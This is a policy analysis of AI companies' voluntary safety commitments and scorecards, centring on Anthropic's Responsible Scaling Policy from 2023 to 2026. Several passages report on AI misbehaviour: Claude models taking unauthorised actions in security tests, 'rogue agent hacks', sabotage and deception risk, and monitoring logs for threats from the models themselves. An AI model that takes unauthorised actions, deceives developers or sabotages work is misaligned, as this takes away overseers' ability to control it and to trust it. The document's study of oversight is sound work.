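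The first seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of the announcement in an archive of AI policy documents, sets out what they promised to do:

1. Test models for dangers before release, partly with independent experts. The industry calls this red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with other companies, governments and researchers.
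3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model.
4. Help outsiders find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways to show that content came from AI.
6. Publish what their systems can and can't do, and which uses are appropriate.
7. Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

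The list includes no promise to withhold a model. GovAI noted at the time that the companies had not explained how their test results would affect release decisions. A company could find a serious danger, publish a report about it and release the model anyway, arguably without breaking its commitments.

The promises also covered fewer models than the announcement suggested. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the July text, which applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. So on the day the companies signed, the promises covered none of their existing products. This looks similar to the way gambling companies often worded their codes to cover little of what they already did, but there was a better reason for it here, since the worst dangers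 were likely to come from future models and the companies kept releasing new ones.

The White House was drafting an executive order and said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. The Associated Press (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had said he would introduce a bill. The companies intended their promises to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. This fits the prediction that companies make promises when government seems likely to legislate, although several technology executives had themselves called for regulation. Some experts and smaller competitors worried that the rules under discussion would favor the big companies, because smaller ones could not afford to comply.

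Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises a "bridge to government action". The White House changed the scope for these companies to cover models more powerful than the company's own best, rather than the industry's best, which many of them would never have surpassed. Apple signed in July 2024. By then President Biden had issued his executive order. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) said the order had built on the companies' promises. The order was later rescinded, but nobody withdrew the promises.

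### How Wang and colleagues scored the promises

The companies had not agreed to any system for checking whether they kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues later built one. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each worth one point, and scored all 16 companies using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores. The vague wording of the commitments was a main cause of their disagreements, which the whole team settled.

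For example, one indicator covered the companies' promise to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". A company earned the point only if it had published evidence that it restricted access to the weights themselves, not just to data or code. OpenAI earned the point, but Anthropic did not, because its policy described tools for managing access without specifying that they covered the weights. Anthropic earned the other two points for weight security, on cybersecurity and on detecting insider threats, so it scored 67 per cent on that commitment. The missing point lowered its overall score by 3.3 percentage points, to 80 per cent.

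Anthropic may well have restricted access to its weights all along. The study measured companies' disclosures more than their conduct, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would have scored zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. Companies also have a better reason for secrecy about security than about most of the other commitments, because a detailed account of their defences could help a thief.

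| Commitment | Average score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Sharing information | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Reports of flaws by outsiders | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 17% | 11 |

The overall average was 52 per cent, according to the published abstract by Wang and colleagues. OpenAI had the highest score, 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, 13 per cent. The researchers list Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero for weight security in one place, but give it full marks in another. Full marks for Palantir would raise the weight security average to 23 per cent.

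The high score for marking AI-generated content is misleading because companies whose models made no sound or images automatically received full marks on all four indicators. Without those indicators, Scale AI's overall score would fall from 37 to 27 per cent. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84 per cent.

On public reporting, all 16 companies described what their systems could do, which also helps market them, but only five published safety evaluations.

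The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four of the signatories launched five days after the White House event, averaged 74 per cent. The other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. The gap could mean that less prominent companies were leaving the leaders to pay for safety, as smaller gambling companies did with donations. But membership itself earned companies up to two points, or about 7 percentage points, and several of the ten hardly built models at all, so a promise to guard model weights meant little for them.

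The researchers were sometimes stricter than the companies. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond what was already public. They were generous elsewhere, giving OpenAI full marks for rewarding outsiders who reported flaws, although Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* had reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's reward scheme excluded problems with its models. OpenAI may have widened the scheme before the end of the year, or the two assessments may have used different standards.

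The study also had no baseline. Salesforce earned its child-protection point for its role in a task force, and the source for this dates from 2019, four years before the company signed. British bookmakers likewise filled much of their 2013 code with things they were already doing. A score of 52 per cent therefore does not measure how much the promises changed the companies' behaviour. It also does not mean that they broke the other 48 per cent. Microsoft's score, for example, was based on Phi-4, a small model that the July text probably did not cover.

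### What Seoul added

The Seoul commitments added safety frameworks, which the White House list had left out. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish its framework before the next AI summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how the company would stay below them, and give the steps it would take if a model reached them. If nothing could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories also reaffirmed most of what others had promised at the White House.

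This was a strong active measure, and the companies had to publish their definitions, whereas Crown Melbourne defined "long periods" in a private policy. But each company would choose its own thresholds, with advice from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and judge for itself whether a model had crossed them. The text says it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, but not who should assess this. Companies could withhold commercially sensitive details if publishing them would do disproportionate harm. They could also change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

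The 16 original signatories included companies from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more had joined by 7 February 2025, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* gives the total as 20. The later signatories appear to be Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

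### Who published a framework, and when

The promise to publish a framework by a fixed date was the easiest part of the Seoul commitments to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dated its first list of frameworks 8 February 2025, two days before the summit began. The list's description names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, which is half the original signatories. METR may have edited the description after that date, and did not intend it to be complete. It omits Naver, for example, which had published a framework in 2024. xAI's document was a draft, which the company said it would revise within three months but took about six to revise.

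The early frameworks also varied in quality. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that graded them, credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing the risks that most worried safety experts, including biological weapons and models that deceive their developers.

By the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies with frameworks.

| Status at the end of 2025 | Companies |
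|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Four of the six companies with no framework had signed in Seoul, so by then they were ten months late. The commitments apply only to models near the frontier, which some of the four may not have been building. That excuse is weaker for Mistral and Zhipu (since renamed Z.ai), which compete with the leading companies. Neither had published a framework by June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

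The companies with the most capable models mostly met the deadline, which fits the prediction that companies keep promises that outsiders can judge as either kept or broken. But the others seem to have faced very few consequences for missing it.

### Models released without safety documents

Disputes over individual models have mostly been about the sixth White House commitment, on public reporting, and the similar promise in Seoul. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them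 and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model.

OpenAI's reply is probably right about the July 2023 wording, which covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier. Google's is less convincing, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models in the world and the public could use it, whether or not Google called it an experiment. But neither set of promises set a deadline for publishing a report after a release, so Google could be three weeks late by any sensible standard and still deny missing one.

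A company can publish its report on time and still have rushed the testing it describes. Transformer cited a Washington Post article in which an OpenAI employee said the company had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o into a week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. Transformer also reported that Meta did not appear to test whether its models could copy themselves, a risk listed in the White House text. Meta replied that it tested whether they could carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which could be an early sign of the same risk.

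Meta has since made a more precise promise in its current framework, committing to publish a specification of how it intends each frontier model to behave, including whether the model should accept being shut down. When the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, it had found no detailed specification for Meta's Muse Spark. The framework was fairly new, so this may have been a delay rather than a broken promise.

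### The case for the pledges

Companies and some outside experts argue that the promises achieved things a law could not have in 2023. Several people told Transformer that voluntary commitments were faster and more flexible than legislation, and let policymakers see early versions of possible rules in practice. Shannon Kellogg, who runs public policy at Amazon, called the White House commitments a "foundation" for work with governments around the world.

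METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first safety framework to September 2023 and counts 12 about two years later. Some companies would have written one anyway, but the cluster of releases around February 2025 suggests that the Seoul deadline made a difference. Several governments have since drawn on the frameworks in legislation.

The Frontier Model Forum is a less certain success. In 2025 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed through it to share information about threats, flaws in their safeguards and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had done so, but it did not say which companies had shared what. Withholding those details may be unavoidable when the information is about how to misuse a model, but it means that outsiders can't check the forum's claim.

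The critics quoted by Transformer did not want to abolish the promises. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, said most of the companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Chris Painter of METR thought companies could not be left to rely on voluntary testing indefinitely and that "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be necessary.

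### The scorecards of 2026

Later assessments have focused more on the quality of companies' frameworks than on whether they published one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks and found the commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its competitors would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median of about 18 per cent. Even 54 per cent is low, so some of the standards may have been unrealistic, but most companies could have raised their scores substantially by copying one another.

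The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, covers nine companies. Seven experts graded them using evidence on 37 indicators, from safety tests to the treatment of whistleblowers.

| Company | Signed Seoul commitments | Framework by June 2026 | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2.01 |
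| Meta | Yes | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | 0.33 |

The top four companies had all signed and published a framework. Below them, signing seems to have made little difference. Alibaba, which never signed, did about as well as Z.ai and better than xAI and Mistral. Nine companies are too few to show whether the commitments had an effect, and the Chinese companies must also follow their own government's rules. Still, the pattern somewhat resembles the chemical industry, where companies that joined the voluntary programme performed no better than those that did not.

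These grades are expert opinions based mostly on what companies publish, and the institute says it has to assume that official reports are truthful. The index also reflects the institute's own views. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could be careful about safety and still disagree with the statement. But two indicators out of 37 are unlikely to explain the large gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

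A tracker launched in December 2026 instead rates how models behave when they work as autonomous agents, so its ratings do not depend on what a company chooses to disclose. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences between the leading models, with the worst results among open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such tests can't show whether a promise caused good behaviour, but they could reveal that a company's models behave worse than its documents suggest.

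The most serious finding in the Future of Life Institute's index concerns the central Seoul promise. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to their limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text has no exception for competition, so a company would struggle to justify going ahead with a model above its own threshold because a rival had done the same. But the text lets companies revise their approach and set their own thresholds. A company can therefore loosen its framework, explain why in public, and still claim to be keeping its word.

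## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic scored highest on that index and is also the easiest company to follow, because it has published each version of its framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first in the industry. In the first version, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Less than nine months later, when the policy no longer required it to stop anything, Anthropic announced that it had met one of the policy's most serious thresholds.

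### How the 2023 policy worked

The policy based what Anthropic could do with a model on how dangerous the model was. It set out AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with the protections that models at that level would need. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon.

Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities at least every three months. The tests were meant to give warning while there was still room for a sixfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a model reached a new level before the matching protections were in place, the company would have to wait. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the commitment: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of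 new models". Anthropic also promised to define each level before it reached the one below, so that it would never have to write the rules for a model it had already built.

The pause was never absolute. Williams and Freund found in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 text let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened this exception in the second version, from October 2024, under which it might lower its safeguards if another developer without equivalent protections passed a threshold or was about to. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

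The policy was much more specific than Crown Melbourne's promise about "long periods", but Anthropic designed the tests, ran them and decided what the results meant.

### The safeguards of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, the first time a model had triggered them. In internal tests, the model was more effective than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for these protections, but applied them as a precaution because it could not clearly rule this out.

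The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content about weapons. Anthropic also improved its detection of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and paid outsiders who found them. Other measures were meant to stop thieves from copying the model's weights. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans that included requiring more than one person to authorise access to the weights and planting fake weights to catch intruders.

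These measures use staff time and computing power. Classifiers can also block legitimate questions from biologists, which is presumably why Anthropic lets some trusted users bypass them. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, emphasised how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken.

The policy plausibly changed what Anthropic did. A safety team can claim engineers' time much more easily when the company has publicly said that it won't release a model until the team's work is finished. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function" and counts it among the policy's successes. A company founded by people worried about AI might have built the classifiers anyway, and no comparison can show whether it would have. But the classifiers were an active measure, applied at the point of sale to a commercially important product, which is more than most of the gambling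 codes achieved. The safeguards were ready by release day, so nobody learned whether Anthropic would have held the model back without them.

Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet eight days before the release. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May, changed a footnote about which thieves the ASL-3 security measures had to stop. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may have been one if no company could realistically stop such people. But the timing was poor, because the standard was about to apply for the first time.

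### Earlier disputes over changed commitments

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024 and listed four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some tasks named in the policy, and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of these shortfalls had posed more than a minimal risk.

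Few gambling companies volunteered anything comparable. Crown did not disclose its customers' long sessions even when a royal commissioner asked its directors to identify possible breaches. But Anthropic responded to the late tests partly by doubling the interval between them to six months. It said that rushing made the tests worse, which is reasonable, and that it had learned to build more flexibility into the policy.

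The next dispute was about Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When Opus 4 came out, Obsolete pointed out that the policy did not define it. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require ASL-4 protections. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which were still missing.

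Obsolete asked what a commitment meant if the company could retract it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson disagreed that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, because the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy had to propose changes and the board had to approve them. The board also had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. The Trust was supposed to appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors.

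Under version 2, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to develop a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3 also removed this threshold and the duty attached to it. Anthropic did publish a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, but the policy no longer requires it to make such a case for later models.

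### What version 3 promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those the company thinks every frontier developer should take. Anthropic says of the second group, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| When AI systems can | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
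|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons worse than past pandemics | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security that could keep out state-backed thieves |
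| Sabotage work that people rely on them for | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors them | A strong argument that they will not commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research | Ambitious security research, full logging of AI development, better safety tests and outside review | A strong argument that even governments, company insiders and the AI itself will not cause a catastrophe |

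The first row is the firmest because the protections already exist and an outsider can test some of them by trying to get past the classifiers. In the lower rows, Anthropic mostly promises to do research and publish reports. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. However, it weakened its promises for more dangerous models, including security against theft by foreign governments, which is now only a recommendation.

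An appendix still provides for a pause in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or until it lost its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It would delay until its safeguards were as good as theirs.

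Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one developer is careless, which is the case people worry about most and arguably the most likely. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence about its rivals is clear enough. A third clause commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor has introduced, if it could do so at a similar cost, but not necessarily to waiting until it has.

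Two kinds of public document are supposed to make up for the lost pause. One kind, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals for security, safeguards against misuse, policy work and alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. Anthropic says the goals are "not hard commitments" but that it will grade itself on them in public. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one goal, set in February 2026, of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in the company's reward programme for outsiders combined. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and stated "moderate confidence" in meeting it. It reported finishing in October, after comparing an automated system with nearly five months of outsiders' results.

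That was a demanding goal with a date and a test, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal. Other goals were easier. In April the company announced that it had achieved two of them: launching some research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. It then replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover all of its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Each report must describe the threats, the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. If the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating the same risks anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

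Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows how detailed these reports can be. The section on AI systems acting against their developers' wishes makes eight main claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also covers ways the argument could be wrong and includes a review of the argument by the company's own AI model, Claude. A reader can disagree with a particular claim, which is hard to do with a bare assurance that a model is safe. But version 3.0 of the policy required an outsider to review the full text only if it covered a highly capable model and the public version left out important information.

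### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues in the policy that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic repeated the argument in June 2026, saying that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in different countries to stop together and check on one another (Quartz, 2026). Checking would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

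British gambling companies had a similar reason to hold back their donations, but a bookmaker that gives £5 million when nobody else does still pays for £5 million of treatment. Anthropic's position is harder in this respect, because a developer that pauses alone may prevent very little if a rival releases an equally dangerous model three months later.

Anthropic also says the science is too immature for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model is too dangerous, or which safeguards will be enough. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its reasoning, the old policy had not produced the agreement Anthropic hoped for about how risky particular models were, especially in biology. Williams and Freund add that the pause commitment gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that a model hadn't reached a threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger very expensive safeguards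 or a halt.

Finally, governments had done less than Anthropic expected. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, wrote that "we misjudged what the environment would look like at this point".

These reasons are serious, but Anthropic concedes in version 3.0 that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". Version 2 already had an exception for that situation. Anthropic could have kept the pause and used the exception when a rival forced it to, but it would then have had to show that the rival had done so. Williams and Freund think this would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding, and on balance they prefer the open change.

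### The critics

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke its word. He accepts that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and praises it for announcing the change before a dangerous model forced a decision. But he objects that people relied on the promise when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it, and that its staff encouraged them to do so.

He has good evidence for this. When a critic complained that the original policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since said that he was describing the conditions and had not promised that they would never change.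 That is a fair reading of his words, but few people who heard "we commit to pause" would have understood it that way.

Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. He and Mowshowitz think a company can be right to break a promise and still deserve to lose trust for having made it. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic now offers only "statements of intent".

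Williams and Freund began with a somewhat negative view and became more positive as they studied the documents. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought it had given up less than the headlines suggested. They also noted that no other frontier developer explained its decisions in such a structured way. They still had several objections. A pause would have signaled to the world that the danger was serious, in a way that a report admitting high risk will not. Other companies might copy the retreat without copying the reports. They also argued that if no company can stop alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for laws that would make everyone stop.

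### What other companies say about rivals

OpenAI had a competitor clause before Anthropic's rewrite. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was looser. It recommended some protections to the whole industry and said the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them.

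On paper, OpenAI's 2025 clause was stricter than Anthropic's version 3, because OpenAI started from a full set of requirements and could relax them only after a rival had actually released a model. Anthropic now starts from a lower set and adds requirements if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful. But any of these clauses could let the least careful company lower the standard for the rest. If one developer releases a dangerous model, a second can cite that release to relax its own safeguards, and a third can then cite both.

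### What a promise is worth if its author can change it

A promise matters most when keeping it becomes difficult, which is also when whoever made it has the most reason to change it. Nobody outside Anthropic's governance can block a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy. By contrast, Victoria's gambling regulator at first had to approve the text of Crown's code of conduct, and ministers later dictated what it must cover.

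Publishing the changes still makes them easier for outsiders to find. British campaigners needed a freedom of information request to learn what the bookmakers had dropped from their draft code, while anyone can compare two versions of Anthropic's policy. Around the time of Opus 4's release, critics noticed both the new security footnote and the older change to the ASL-4 promise. The older change was harder to trace because it appeared in a marked-up document but not in the main list of versions.

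Publicity also means that a change brings bad headlines and lost trust. This probably deters a company from changes that gain it little, but is unlikely to deter a change that keeps it from falling behind in a market worth many billions of dollars.

Amendments do not always weaken a policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, requires the company to disclose every redaction. But Version 3.0 had promised the full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, which would have let many people notice if the public version was misleading. Version 3.4 weakened that promise, guaranteeing the full text to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest.

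### Slowing down without a promise

Mowshowitz wrote in April 2026 that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, he would publicly admit he had been wrong about it. The company has since slowed down several times.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unauthorised actions during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company then suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on unreleased models for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Most of the training had resumed by September. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already announced a similar pause.

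These pauses followed embarrassing incidents, so they are weak evidence of what the company would do before anything had gone wrong. A delay announced on 30 November is better evidence. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

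Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the delay uses up half of it. But outsiders have no earlier published schedule, so they can't easily tell how much of the delay would have happened anyway.

The delays also weaken the argument against acting alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But Anthropic evidently thought it could accept some delay while its rivals kept going. In February, when it dropped its promise of an open-ended delay, it could have promised a limited one instead. Version 3.4 says only that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its specific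 commitments don't cover.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

The policy's most far-reaching threshold concerns AI that speeds up the development of better AI. Under version 3.4, Anthropic reaches this threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if it should "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration likely.

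Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. The policy gives an example in which a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so the threshold would require roughly that much in a single year. Doubling researchers' output would not be enough, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

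Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amendment to its stock market listing documents, that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on "what we expect from future models" and its general pace of progress, not on observations of current ones. A document dated the previous day said that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The statements are consistent because one was about a single model and the other was about where the company's research was heading.

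The word "expect" matters because measurements of progress lag behind the research that produced it, so a company that waited for proof might act months too late. In its first filing, in October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a major acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July.

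But a decision based on forecasts is hard for outsiders to check. In the filing, Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors therefore learned of the decision through a filing in which the law punishes misleading statements. The voluntary policy had not required Anthropic to announce the decision at once.

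Once the threshold is met, the policy calls for Anthropic to carry out its own plan, shown in the last row of the table. It must pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for threats from staff or from the models themselves. It must also examine its models' behaviour systematically and get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. The company had reported meeting that last goal a month earlier, and had launched the security projects in April. It must publish its findings in Risk Reports and have at least one independent expert review them. The last report came out in August, so the next is due by February 2027.

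None of this requires a pause. Anthropic would have to delay its models if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up, but Amodei's remark that developers are only months apart suggests that it doesn't believe it has such a lead. It would also have to delay them if all its competitors had contained the risk and its own safeguards were worse than theirs.

Version 2.2 would have been more demanding, because under it a dramatic acceleration of AI progress called for safeguards beyond ASL-3. Anthropic would have had to stop if it couldn't provide them, unless it invoked the exception for reckless competitors. But that version applied to individual models and made no provision for expected trends, so Anthropic might have argued in November that no existing model had triggered the requirement. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still listed July's version 3.4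 as the latest.

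## Who checks the AI developers

Anthropic decided for itself in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days before Anthropic announced this, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own estimate of the speed-up after eleven weeks inside the company. Among the gambling cases, only the royal commission into Crown saw as much of how a company worked, and it could compel evidence, whereas METR needed Anthropic's permission. A month earlier, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, one of whom said he was fired over how he had communicated with METR.

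### How METR estimated the speed-up

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. In mid-October Anthropic announced that a METR team had "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that this meant six people had company equipment, workspace and internal tools.

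The main measurement used an index that combines results from many AI tests into one score. The research group Epoch AI devised the index, and Anthropic has its own version. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and that date.

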